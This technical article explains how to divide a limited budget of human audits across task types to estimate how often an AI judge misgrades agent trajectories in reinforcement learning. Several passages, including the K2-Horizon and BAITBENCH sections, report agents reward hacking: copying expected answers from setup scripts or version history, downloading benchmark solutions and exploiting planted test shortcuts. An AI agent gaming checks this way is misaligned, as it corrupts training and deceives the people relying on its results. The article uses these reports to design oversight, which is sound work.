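# Stratified allocation of human audits across agent task types

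## What the audit measures and why it is divided by task type

Stratified auditing checks an automated grader with a limited amount of human labour. The people running the audit sort the graded work into groups, choose how many items to inspect in each, and draw those items at random. Survey statisticians developed the method for populations whose parts differ. A newer use is in training AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a browser, a terminal or a code editor. A second language model often grades the agent's work, and the agent learns from those grades, but there are far too many for people to check them all.

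### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks, a program or a model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. The full record of one attempt (the agent's reasoning, its actions, the results its tools returned, and its final output) is called a trajectory. For some tasks a fixed rule can do the scoring, for instance by testing whether a file exists. But somebody has to write a rule for each task, and *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such rules fail: they cannot cover every valid answer, they break when the application changes version, and their stored answers become outdated, as when a company appoints a new chief executive. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), which deals with agents that operate graphical interfaces, uses the common alternative, a language model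 that reads the trajectory and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. A model in that role is called the judge.

The training algorithm uses the 1 or 0 as a reward. *Mosaic* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds on group relative policy optimization, in which the agent tries the same task several times. Each trajectory's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the actions in that trajectory more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts and the judge accepts two. The mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.43, and each accepted trajectory gets an advantage of about +1.73. If one of the two actually failed, the algorithm reinforces it as strongly as the real success. Now suppose all eight failed and the judge wrongly accepts one. Its advantage is about +2.65. So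 on tasks the agent cannot yet do, the algorithm reinforces a lone wrong acceptance more strongly than either accepted trajectory in the first example, and there is no real success for it to reinforce as well.

Wrong rejections also distort the update, and both errors enter the arithmetic in the same way. Researchers worry more about wrong acceptances because an agent can learn to produce them. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) argues that wrong acceptances teach an agent to produce incorrect trajectories, while wrong rejections mostly waste good examples. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes countermeasures, such as accepting a trajectory only when repeated queries to the judge all agree, but still counts the judge's robustness under sustained training as an open problem.

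Some evidence points the other way. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which small models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". On training questions, a judge accepted the wrong answers of the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the gap was 3 points, so most wrong acceptances were specific to individual training questions. The result may not carry over to agents that take hundreds of actions, since they have more room to find a general trick than a model giving a one-line answer. It is still a good reason to measure both kinds of error.

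### Why people check only some trajectories

An audit is a careful human check of one trajectory, ending in a verdict that can be compared with the judge's. Training produces trajectories much faster than people can read them. *Forge* (2026), from the AI company MiniMax, reported that the company's training system processed samples on the scale of millions a day, though a "sample" need not be a whole trajectory. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, needed more than 5,000 person-hours to label 305 computer-use tasks, with annotators spending 5 to 20 hours on each. A pass-or-fail audit is quicker because annotators don't have to label every step, as they did there. But even at half an hour each, auditing 50,000 trajectories would take 25,000 hours, while auditing 600 would take 300 hours.

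Published checks of judges are therefore small. *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains an agent on a judge's verdicts, compared those verdicts with human labels on 100 trajectories and found agreement of 89% on quality, 83% on faithfulness and 81% on utility. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, experts re-checked verdicts on 500 sampled tasks.

People also make mistakes. In the part of Lù and colleagues' data that was labelled twice, two expert annotators agreed 89.3% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded. On cases that Wan and colleagues selected because they were hard, a human expert accepted 84.1% of the real successes, and 80.3% of the trajectories the expert accepted were real successes. One remedy is to have other annotators check the labels. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a second annotator independently relabelled 30% of some agents' trajectories, sampled by task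 category, and a third settled disagreements. The basic definitions nevertheless assume that the audit's verdict is correct.

### The two-by-two table

Take a judge that accepts 60% of trajectories. Audits show that 90% of the accepted trajectories truly succeeded, and so did 20% of the rejected ones. Every trajectory then falls into one of four cells:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
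|---|---|---|---|
| Truly successful | 54% | 8% | 62% |
| Truly failed | 6% | 32% | 38% |
| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

The **judge error rate** is the share of all trajectories on which the verdict is wrong, here 6% + 8% = 14%. The **false positive rate** is the share of failed trajectories that the judge accepts, 6/38 = 0.158. The **false negative rate** is the share of successful trajectories that the judge rejects, 8/62 = 0.129. Its complement, 54/62 = 0.871, is the true positive rate.

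**Youden's J** is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, or equivalently one minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. Here it is 0.871 − 0.158 = 0.713. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that accepts failures as readily as successes scores 0, whatever its error rate, so J bears on whether an agent can learn anything from the verdicts. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) calls J the "discrimination gap". *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues) uses the medical testing terms sensitivity, which is the true positive rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate.

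Two easily confused numbers in the table are the share of the judge's acceptances that are failures (10%) and the share of failures that the judge accepts (15.8%). The first changes with the agent's success rate, even if the judge treats successes and failures exactly as before. The judge's acceptance rate is also a poor guide to its accuracy. At 60%, it is close to the true success rate of 62% only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel.

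A single number is not enough to describe a judge's errors because it does not separate false positives from false negatives. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing judge called WebJudge against human labels on two sets of web trajectories. On the first set its false positive rate was 0.22 and its false negative rate 0.33; on the second they were 0.40 and 0.12. Its error rate rose from 28% to 36%, but J barely changed (0.45 and 0.48). On the second set WebJudge accepted four in ten failed trajectories, and accepting failures is the worse kind of mistake when a judge supplies rewards.

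### Estimating the error rate from a sample

In an invented example, a training run has produced 50,000 trajectories of five task types, and the budget covers 600 audits. The table includes the true error rates, which a real auditor would not know, so that estimates from the sample can be compared with them.

| Task type (invented) | Trajectories | Share of all | True judge error rate | Contribution to overall rate |
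|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 24,000 | 48% | 4% | 1.92 points |
| Web navigation | 15,000 | 30% | 15% | 4.50 points |
| Office documents | 8,000 | 16% | 10% | 1.60 points |
| Research reports | 2,500 | 5% | 30% | 1.50 points |
| Database administration | 500 | 1% | 20% | 0.20 points |
| All | 50,000 | 100% | 9.72% | 9.72 points |

The most basic design is simple random sampling, which gives every possible set of 600 trajectories the same chance of selection. The share of errors in the sample is the estimate of the overall error rate. A different sample would give a slightly different estimate, and the **standard error** measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true rate. For a proportion $p$ and $n$ audits, it is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or 1.2 percentage points in the invented example. A 95% **confidence interval** is a range computed from the sample by a method that includes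 the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. With this many audits, it extends roughly two standard errors, or about 2.4 percentage points, on each side of the estimate.

In *ANCHOR* (2026), for example, annotators checked 100 randomly drawn trajectories without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on 87 (95% interval: 79.0% to 92.2%). *ANCHOR* drew the sample after the judge had filtered the trajectories, so the result measures agreement on those the judge accepted and provides little information about good trajectories it rejected.

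In the invented example, 600 random audits estimate the overall error rate quite well, but they estimate the rates for small task types badly. About six of the 600 would fall on database administration, where the true error rate is 20%, so the estimate would have a standard error of 16 percentage points. There is about a one-in-four chance that those six audits would find no errors.

This matters because judges perform differently on different kinds of work. Lù and colleagues measured the precision of 12 judges on five web benchmarks, where precision is the share of accepted trajectories that truly succeeded. One judge, built on GPT-4o, scored 69.8% overall, but 94.6% on WorkArena, a set of basic tasks on a workplace platform, and 63.0% on the harder WorkArena++. These judges are older and were graded on benchmark runs, not during training. Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds,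 but a spread of more than 30 points is hard to explain by success rates alone.

Judging errors in a small category can also cause damage that overall figures don't show. In one experiment by Yue and Vance, the 750 training questions included 12 that the model answered correctly about capitals of former states, and a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. The model was then tested on former-state capitals it had known before training, using questions it had not trained on, and it refused to answer 98% of them. Neither its accuracy nor its overall rate of "I don't know" showed the loss. The experiment used short factual answers rather than agent trajectories, but the 12 questions made up 1.6% of the training set, about the same share as database administration in the invented example.

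Dividing the audit deals with this directly. The auditors sort all trajectories into non-overlapping groups, called **strata** (singular: stratum), before drawing any. In the invented example each task type is one stratum. A **stratum weight** $W_h$ is the share of all trajectories in stratum $h$, such as 0.48 for coding. The auditors then draw a separate random sample of $n_h$ trajectories from each stratum. If $\hat p_h$ is the share of judge errors among those $n_h$ audits, the stratified estimate of the overall error rate is

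$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h .$$

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated draws equals the true rate, however unevenly the auditors spread their work across task types. Within a stratum, every trajectory has the same chance of selection, so $\hat p_h$ is right on average whether $n_h$ is 5 or 500. The weights come from counting all the trajectories, so they add no sampling error. The weighted sum of the true stratum rates is, by definition, the true overall rate.

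Omitting the weights biases the estimate of the overall error rate. Suppose the auditors in the invented example audit 120 trajectories of each type. They should expect about 95 errors in 600 audits, a raw rate of 15.8%, because research reports and database administration are heavily over-represented. Weighting each type's error rate by its share of trajectories brings the expected estimate back to 9.72%.

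Choi and colleagues tested the estimator by simulation on exam questions with known answers, using a language model's stated confidence to form the strata. Over 5,000 repeated partial audits, the estimates centred on the model's true accuracy of 80.54% under each way of splitting the audits that they tried, even though stated confidence was often a poor guide to correctness. The estimate is unbiased even when the stratum labels are inaccurate or meaningless, as long as trajectories are selected at random within each stratum. If an auditor skips the longest trajectories, the estimate may be biased.

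Uneven spreading does change the precision. Apart from a small correction for drawing without replacement, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h},$$

and a rule named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman picks the audit numbers that make it smallest. Whether that is the right thing to minimise depends on what the audit is for.

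### Three goals that need different designs

**One overall error rate** measures how noisy the rewards are across the whole run, but large task types dominate it. In the invented example, coding and web navigation account for two thirds of all judge errors. If the error rate on database administration tripled to 60%, the overall rate would rise only from 9.72% to 10.12%. An audit designed only to estimate the overall rate can therefore nearly ignore the rare types.

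**An error rate for each task type** requires a reasonable number of audits in every type, because the number needed depends little on the type's size. At a true error rate of 20%, a standard error of 4 percentage points requires about 100 audits in a type with 24,000 trajectories and about 83 in a type with 500. Spreading audits this way leaves fewer for the large types, which makes the overall rate somewhat less precise.

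When the goal is **a decision for each task type**, the number of audits needed depends on how far the error rate is from a threshold. Suppose the developers in the invented example will use the judge's rewards only where its error rate is below 10%. For coding, 100 audits that find 4 errors give a 95% interval from about 1% to just under 10%, which is barely enough to show that the rate is below the threshold. For research reports, 12 errors in 40 audits put the whole interval above 15%, so the auditors can stop there, although they still know the rate only roughly. The error rate for office documents is exactly 10%, so no sample short of nearly all 8,000 could reliably show whether it is below the threshold, and the audits would be more useful on other task types.

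## Defining the population and choosing the strata

An audit estimate describes only the trajectories that the auditors could have drawn, so they start by listing them. This list, which survey statisticians call the **sampling frame**, has one row for every trajectory the judge scored during the audit period, which might be a day of training or a thousand updates. Each row holds an identifier, the task, the attempt number, the judge's verdict, and anything else the auditors may want to sort by, such as length or the number of tool calls. All of this comes from logs, so building the list takes almost no human time.

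Trajectories can go missing from such lists. Attempts that crash or time out may never reach the log, and training code may drop groups in which every attempt got the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. Such groups are common. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, scored 24,998 groups of eight answers that a small language model gave to maths problems, and in about two thirds of the groups all eight answers got the same score. These groups belong in the frame because the judge's errors can produce them. If a judge accepts all eight attempts when four of them failed, the agent loses a contrast it could have learned from. A column marking such groups lets auditors compute a second error rate for only the trajectories that changed the model.

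If the sampling frame is deliberately narrow, the audit's result applies only to the attempts inside it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on its open models, describes a check of the largest model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. The model made 8 attempts at each of 89 tasks, and 500 of the 712 attempts passed the benchmark's tests. A language model reviewed those 500 and flagged 24 (4.8%) for exploiting something in the environment instead of solving the task. Like the sample in *ANCHOR*, this frame leaves out good attempts that failed the tests. The attempts also came from a benchmark run, and the 4.8% reflects a model's judgment rather than a human audit.

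### Several attempts at one task

Auditors must also decide whether to draw single trajectories or to draw tasks and read every attempt at each one. Drawing tasks saves work because an auditor has to understand each task and set up its environment only once. Its drawback is that errors on the same task tend to occur together.

The 24 flags in *K2-Horizon* were on only 10 of the 89 tasks. If they had been spread at random over the passing attempts, they would have covered about 20 tasks. Five were on one task, where the agent copied the fix from the public repository of the task's software project. Auditors with time to read 96 of the 712 attempts would have a 22% chance of missing every flagged attempt if they read all eight attempts at 12 random tasks, but about a 3% chance if they drew the 96 at random from the whole list.

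The **intraclass correlation**, written $\rho$, measures this clumping. It is 0 when errors on two attempts at one task are no more alike than errors on attempts at different tasks, and 1 when the judge is either right on every attempt at a task or wrong on every one. The variance of an average over $m$ attempts contains $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances. If each attempt has variance $\sigma^2$, these add up to

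$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[\,1 + (m-1)\rho\,\bigr].$$

The term in square brackets is the **design effect**, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. Dividing the number of audits by the design effect gives the number of independent audits that would be equally informative.

Xin estimated the correlation at 0.530 (95% interval: 0.500 to 0.560). With eight attempts per task, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.71, so the eight are equivalent to about 1.7 independent attempts. In the invented example, using the 600 audits on all eight attempts at 75 tasks would be equivalent to about 127 independent audits. The standard error of the overall error rate would rise from 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points.

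That correlation comes from rule-based checkers of maths answers, so it is only a placeholder for judges of agents. It varied widely with the form of the answer, from roughly zero for answers with units or percent signs to 0.69 for answers with square roots. A partial run with a larger model gave 0.66. Some of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the problem, which all eight answers share. The cause doesn't affect an audit's precision unless the auditors stratify by difficulty, which would move part of the correlation into differences between strata. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found no training studies of agentic verification, so auditors will have to measure the correlation on their own runs.

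The simplest remedy is to draw single trajectories at random. If the agent in the invented example makes eight attempts at every task, a random 600 of the 50,000 trajectories will include only about 25 pairs that share a task. Drawing tasks and then one attempt from each also works, but if some tasks have more attempts than others, each audit must be weighted by its task's number of attempts. Reading two attempts per task has a design effect of 1.53, so the pair gives as much information as 1.31 independent audits. The second reading is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than about 30% of the first.

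Correlation also limits how much auditors can learn about future tasks, however they draw the sample. The 500 database administration trajectories in the invented example come from only about 60 tasks. Auditing all 500 would give the exact error rate for that period, but at the same correlation they would provide only as much evidence about new database tasks as about 106 independent trajectories.

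Tasks can also be related to each other. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated eight equally good systems on 400 coding tasks from 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent led to a false difference between systems in 18.8% of the simulations, compared with 3.5% when tasks were grouped by repository. Auditors should therefore record the repository, website or application behind each task, even if they never stratify by it.

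### Fixing the strata before the draw

Every trajectory must belong to exactly one stratum, assigned using only information that exists before the audit. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues make this assignment the first step and allow no changes afterwards.

Many tasks fit several types. In the OSWorld-Pro benchmark of computer-use tasks, Wang and colleagues found that a task needed 3.45 applications on average, and 109 of the 305 tasks needed at least four. An agent might look up figures on the web, put them into a spreadsheet and write a report on them. Auditors can rank the types and assign each task to the first one that applies. Xin did this with maths answers, which could carry several of 17 labels but counted under the highest-ranking one. In an audit it makes sense to rank the rarest type first,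 so that its few tasks aren't assigned to larger types. If mixed tasks are numerous, and the judge seems to handle them differently, they can have a stratum of their own. Labelling each task, rather than each attempt, keeps all attempts at a task in the same type.

Wrong labels leave the overall estimate unbiased, as explained earlier, but they can distort the estimate for a small type if even a small share of a large type is mislabelled as belonging to it. Suppose a classifier in the invented example labels 480 coding trajectories, 2% of the coding total, as database administration. That stratum now holds 980 trajectories with an error rate of 12.2%. Its weight grows in proportion, so the weighted sum is still 9.72%. But a reader would conclude that the judge's error rate on database administration is about 12%, when it is 20% on real database work.

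Moving audited trajectories to a different stratum biases the overall estimate. Suppose the auditors find 4 errors in 100 coding audits, decide that two of those four trajectories were really database administration, and move them. Thousands of unread trajectories keep their old labels, and the weights stay the same. The coding estimate drops from 4% to about 2%. If database administration had 2 errors in 10 audits, it now has 4 in 12. Coding has 48 times the weight, so the rise in the database estimate only partly offsets the drop, and the overall estimate falls by about 0.8 points. Auditors should record the corrected type in a separate column and leave each audit in the stratum from which they drew it.

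Badly chosen strata waste an opportunity to reduce the standard error. The variance of a single audit result splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \sum_h W_h\,p_h(1-p_h) \;+\; \sum_h W_h\,(p_h-p)^2 .$$

Audit results vary both within strata and between them. If each stratum gets audits in proportion to its size, the variation between strata no longer contributes to the sampling error. If the strata have identical error rates, there is no such variation to remove, so the audit is about as precise as a simple random sample. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) checked this with real human labels in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. When they shuffled the automatic scores that defined their strata, making the strata meaningless, the average error was close to that of sampling without score strata.

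In the invented example, stratifying by the five task types reduces the variance surprisingly little. Only 0.0046 of the total variance of 0.0878 lies between types, so the standard error falls from 1.21 to 1.18 points. Stratifying would help more with a variable that picks out a fifth of the trajectories, on which the judge is wrong 40% of the time, and leaves an error rate of 2.15% on the rest. The overall error rate would still be 9.72%, but the standard error would be 1.04 points. Reaching that precision without stratification would take about 35% more audits. Task types are still useful as strata because developers want an estimate for each type, but for a more precise overall estimate, auditors need variables that separate right verdicts from wrong ones more sharply.

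### Variables that predict judge errors

Task family is the obvious candidate for defining the strata, and AgentRewardBench has the most detailed evidence for it. Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four language models. The table gives the precision of three of their 12 judges, as a percentage of the trajectories each judge accepted.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | NNetNav |
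|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (research on the open web) | 77.8 | 87.5 | 20.8 |
| VisualWebArena (tasks that need images) | 63.0 | 61.0 | 54.5 |
| WebArena (shopping, forums, maps) | 70.2 | 69.3 | 54.3 |
| WorkArena (basic office workflows) | 94.6 | 85.0 | 77.3 |
| WorkArena++ (harder office workflows) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 43.2 |
| All | 69.8 | 68.8 | 52.5 |

The GPT-4o and Claude judges read a text version of the final web page, while NNetNav reads a summary of how the pages changed. Eleven of the 12 judges did best on WorkArena, and none exceeded 65% on VisualWebArena. The split between WorkArena and WorkArena++ matters for defining strata because both use the same workplace software, and an audit that combined them as "office tasks" would average acceptances that are nearly always right with acceptances that are wrong more than a third of the time. AssistantBench supplied only 33 tasks,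 so its figures are the least certain. Even so, a drop from 87.5% to 20.8% suggests that strata that suit one judge may not suit another.

Length appears to matter even more. Ameur and colleagues report an earlier reanalysis of the same data, which they did not rerun. It sorted trajectories into thirds by length. Three judges recognised 84%, 88% and 88% of the real successes in the shortest third, but 18%, 36% and 48% in the longest, which included attempts that hit the step limit. Two of these judges would have given no reward to most of the long successes.

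This fall in sensitivity raises the judge error rate more when long attempts succeed more often. If 10% of long attempts succeed, missing 64% of successes adds 6.4 percentage points to the error rate in that stratum, and if half succeed, it adds 32 points. The reanalysis does not show that length itself causes the errors, since long attempts often involve hard tasks.

Difficulty is also worth trying as a stratification variable. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker working without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Auditors seldom have a difficulty rating, but they can instead use the share of attempts at a task that the judge accepted. The judge's errors distort this share, which makes it less useful as a variable but still valid.

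These judges date from early 2025, and newer ones are better. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods with five language models on 931 labelled trajectories of agents operating phones. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, and the best result came from a simple method that shows the model a series of screenshots. The AgentRewardBench method, adapted to phones, scored 82.8% to 89.3%.

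A judge with a better average score can still be much less accurate on some questions than on others. OSWorld-Pro compared GPT-5.6 judges with human annotators at each step of a trajectory, using a score out of 100 that gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight. The largest model scored 94.3 on whether the agent had completed a subgoal, against 97.6 for people, but only 61.9 on whether the subgoal was possible, against 91.6 for people. Annotators marked 15.3% of cases as impossible, while the same model marked 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% at its highest reasoning setting. Developers often add impossible tasks to a training set to teach an agent to stop. If the set includes such tasks, they should form a separate stratum.

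Long trajectories are still hard for some newer judges. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, gave judges two trajectories for the same task and asked which was better. Accuracy held up below 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Comparing two trajectories was probably harder than accepting or rejecting one would have been. Accuracy also varied by task family. GPT-5 chose correctly on 84.8% of pairs about refusing unsafe requests, but on only 45.8% of pairs about hard planning over several turns.

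The same study gives a reason to stratify by tool use. When a task needed no tools, judges often marked down a direct answer and preferred a trajectory with unnecessary calls. After a tool failed, they tended to give credit for any retry, even an exact repeat of the failed call. Counts of tool calls and repeated calls are easy to extract from logs. They should predict errors best when combined with task type, since twenty calls are normal for a coding task but suspicious for a simple question.

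The judge's verdict is available for every trajectory, and it can strongly predict whether a human would agree with the judge. Merlo and colleagues had three language models grade how relevant documents were to search queries, then tested which features predicted whether a grade matched the human one. The grade itself was a much better predictor than the model's confidence in it, scoring 0.21 to 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, compared with 0.03 to 0.26 for confidence. In the best case, stratified sampling needed 85% fewer human labels than simple random sampling for the same margin of error. Judging search relevance is much simpler than judging whether an agent succeeded, so auditors shouldn't count on savings that large.

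How much splitting by verdict helps depends on the judge. In the phone study, one language model tended to reject good trajectories and another tended to accept bad ones. With a lenient judge, errors are concentrated among the acceptances, and the split isolates them. With the judge from the earlier two-by-two table, which was wrong on 10% of acceptances and 20% of rejections, the split cuts the variance by only 2%. It is still useful because it guarantees audits of both acceptances and rejections. Estimating the false positive rate requires the total number of failed trajectories, including those the judge rejected, and an audit of acceptances alone can't supply that.

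Confidence scores did better in experiments by Liu and colleagues, who sorted items into ten bins by an automatic judge's score and estimated the average human preference between two responses. This cut the mean squared error by 7% to 38% compared with sampling without the bins. However, they used the bins to predict human preferences, while an audit needs to predict the judge's errors, which can occur even when its confidence is high.

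The last candidate is the opportunity to cheat. Of the 24 attempts flagged in *K2-Horizon*, eight read the expected answer from a setup script, five used ground truth left in files such as the version history, and four downloaded the benchmark's own solution. These openings are properties of the environment, so someone can look for them before drawing the sample, for instance by checking which tasks have internet access or leave their answers on disk. Tasks with such openings are a sensible stratum if the judge sees only the final result, because a copied answer looks like a correct one. An agent may also learn to cause wrong acceptances on purpose in these tasks.

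How often agents cheat is a separate quantity from how often the judge is wrong. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents machine learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the public test score but failed on hidden data. In one family of tasks, the agent could look up answers because the same users or devices appeared in the training and test data. Two language models judged 82.5% of those runs to be cheating. The rate was 72.5% where test rows had near-copies in the training data, and 16.3% where the labels were random and there was nothing to learn.

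The two judges agreed least on the family with the least cheating, where one flagged 11.7% of runs and the other 21.0%. Auditors who allocated their effort by cheating rate would have spent most of it on the first two families, where the verdicts were probably easier to get right. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since both judges may make the same mistake. These judges also saw the score on hidden data, which reveals the shortcut. A judge without that score might accept most of the cheating runs, and then the error rate would rise with the cheating rate.

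### How many strata a budget can carry

With many candidate variables, it is easy to define too many strata. Five task types, two verdicts and three lengths already make 30. A budget of 600 audits averages 20 per stratum, but under proportional allocation database administration gets only six, one for each of its six strata. Adding more variables soon leaves many strata with too few audits to be useful.

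Liu and colleagues had 100 human labels to allocate across HelpSteer3, a collection of preference judgments in four task groups. Ten score bins per group made 40 strata, 30 of which received only two labels each. Five bins per group gave a smaller error. Rounding is probably part of the reason, because with an average of 2.5 labels per stratum, whole numbers can't closely match the sizes of the strata. Neighbouring bins also tend to have similar averages, so each further split removes less variance than the one before.

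Estimating the variance within a stratum requires at least two audits, and many more when errors are rare. At an error rate of 4%, there is a 92% chance that both audits will find the judge correct. The estimated variance for that stratum is then zero, and a confidence interval built from many such strata will be far too narrow.

A workable design keeps a separate estimate for every task type and splits only the types with enough trajectories to fill the smaller strata. In the invented example, the auditors might divide coding and web navigation by verdict and length, divide office documents and research reports by verdict alone, and leave database administration whole. With two verdicts and three lengths, that makes 17 strata with an average of 35 audits each.

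Length, confidence and difficulty are continuous, so somebody has to choose the cut points. The statisticians Tore Dalenius and Joseph Hodges proposed a rule for this in 1959. Sort the values into many narrow classes, count the items in each, take the square root of each count, and add up the roots. Then cut the running total into equal parts. Here is the rule applied to the 15,000 web navigation trajectories, with invented lengths:

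| Steps in trajectory (invented) | Trajectories | Square root | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 4,900 | 70 | 70 |
| 11–20 | 3,600 | 60 | 130 |
| 21–30 | 2,500 | 50 | 180 |
| 31–40 | 1,600 | 40 | 220 |
| 41–50 | 900 | 30 | 250 |
| 51–60 | 900 | 30 | 280 |
| 61–70 | 400 | 20 | 300 |
| 71–80 | 100 | 10 | 310 |
| 81–90 | 100 | 10 | 320 |

For three strata, the ideal cuts are at one third and two thirds of 320, or about 107 and 213. The nearest running totals are 130 and 220, so the cuts fall after 20 and 40 steps. The strata contain 8,500, 4,100 and 2,400 trajectories. Three equal groups of 5,000 would have had boundaries at about 10 and 26 steps, and the last group would have mixed attempts of 27 steps with attempts of 90. The square root is a compromise between equal counts and equal ranges of length.

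The rule approximates the best cuts for estimating the average of the stratifying variable, which here is length. It works for judge errors to the extent that they rise steadily with length. If the judge becomes less accurate beyond a known length, such as 32,000 tokens, a cut belongs there. Attempts that stopped at the step limit may need their own stratum, because many are unfinished.

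## Dividing a fixed audit budget among task types

After defining the strata, the auditors have to split the 600 audits among them. The variance formula for the stratified estimate shows which split gives the most precise estimate of the overall judge error rate. That split is neither equal across task types nor proportional to their sizes.

### Deriving Neyman allocation

Let $S_h=\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$ be the standard deviation of a single audit result in stratum $h$. The variance formula from earlier then becomes

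$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\sum_h \frac{(W_hS_h)^2}{n_h}.$$

Adding one audit to stratum $h$ lowers its term by $(W_hS_h)^2/[n_h(n_h+1)]$, or roughly $(W_hS_h/n_h)^2$. The first few audits in a stratum therefore help a great deal, and later ones help less. If the ratio $W_hS_h/n_h$ is higher for web navigation than for coding, moving an audit from coding to web navigation reduces the overall variance. Such moves stop helping when the ratio is the same in every stratum. With $n$ audits in total, that happens when

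$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_hS_h}{\sum_k W_kS_k}.$$

Under **Neyman allocation**, a stratum gets more audits if it is large or if the judge's accuracy varies a lot from one trajectory to the next. A small sample is enough where the judge is almost always right.

A second derivation proves that no other split does better. Write $T$ for the sum $\sum_k W_kS_k$. Multiplying out the square confirms that

$$\sum_h \frac{(W_hS_h)^2}{n_h} = \frac{T^2}{n} + \sum_h n_h\left(\frac{W_hS_h}{n_h}-\frac{T}{n}\right)^2 .$$

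The first term on the right is the same for every split. The second is a sum of squares, so it is never negative and is zero only under Neyman allocation. Neyman (1934) used this argument, dividing the variance into three terms, only one of which depended on the split.

The Russian statistician Alexander Tschuprow had published the result in 1923, but Fienberg and Tanur (1995), who reviewed the dispute over priority, credit Neyman's paper with a pivotal role in applying it to real surveys. William Cochran's textbook *Sampling Techniques* (1977) became a standard reference for the method. Neyman had tried the method in a survey of the Polish working class, where some districts had many workers and others hardly any. He warned that a wrong adjustment can give a larger variance than proportional allocation, and he recommended proportional allocation whenever surveyors can't tell in advance what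 will vary.

Choi and colleagues give a more formal reason for that advice. For a fixed total $\sum_h n_h$, any sum of the form $\sum_h a_h/n_h$ is smallest when $n_h$ is proportional to $\sqrt{a_h}$. This gives Neyman allocation when $a_h=(W_hS_h)^2$ and proportional allocation when $a_h=W_h^2$. In the second case, the sum comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance of a large estimation error whatever the true error rates are. Proportional allocation is therefore sensible for auditors who know nothing about the error rates.

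### The five task types

The next table applies the three rules to the invented example. It uses the true error rates, which real auditors would have to estimate, for instance from a pilot audit.

| Task type (invented) | $W_h$ | $S_h$ | $W_hS_h$ | Equal | Proportional | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.48 | 0.196 | 0.0941 | 120 | 288 | 204 |
| Web navigation | 0.30 | 0.357 | 0.1071 | 120 | 180 | 233 |
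| Office documents | 0.16 | 0.300 | 0.0480 | 120 | 96 | 104 |
| Research reports | 0.05 | 0.458 | 0.0229 | 120 | 30 | 50 |
| Database administration | 0.01 | 0.400 | 0.0040 | 120 | 6 | 9 |
| Standard error of overall rate | | | | 1.39 points | 1.18 points | 1.13 points |

The values of $W_hS_h$ add up to 0.2761, so coding gets 600 × 0.0941/0.2761, or 204 audits. Coding makes up almost half of the trajectories but gets only about a third of the audits, because the judge is rarely wrong on coding tasks. Equal allocation is less precise than simple random sampling, which has a standard error of 1.21 points, because it uses 240 audits on two task types that together make up 6% of the trajectories.

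Proportional allocation would need about 655 audits to match the precision of Neyman allocation with 600, and equal allocation would need about 912. Nine database audits still leave a standard error of 13 percentage points on the error rate for database tasks. Developers who need to know about rare task types therefore have to add a guaranteed minimum number of audits, or audit floor, for each.

Neyman allocation improves only a little on proportional allocation here, and the reason applies to most yes-or-no measurements. The difference between the two variances is

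$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_h W_h\,(S_h-T)^2 ,$$

where $T$ is also the weighted average of the standard deviations. The gain therefore depends on how much the standard deviations differ, and they differ much less than the error rates do. The judge is wrong 7.5 times as often on research reports as on coding, but the standard deviation is only 2.3 times as large. Between error rates of 10% and 90% the standard deviation stays between 0.3 and 0.5. The textbook chapter *Stratification*, citing Cochran, also describes the gain over proportional allocation as small.

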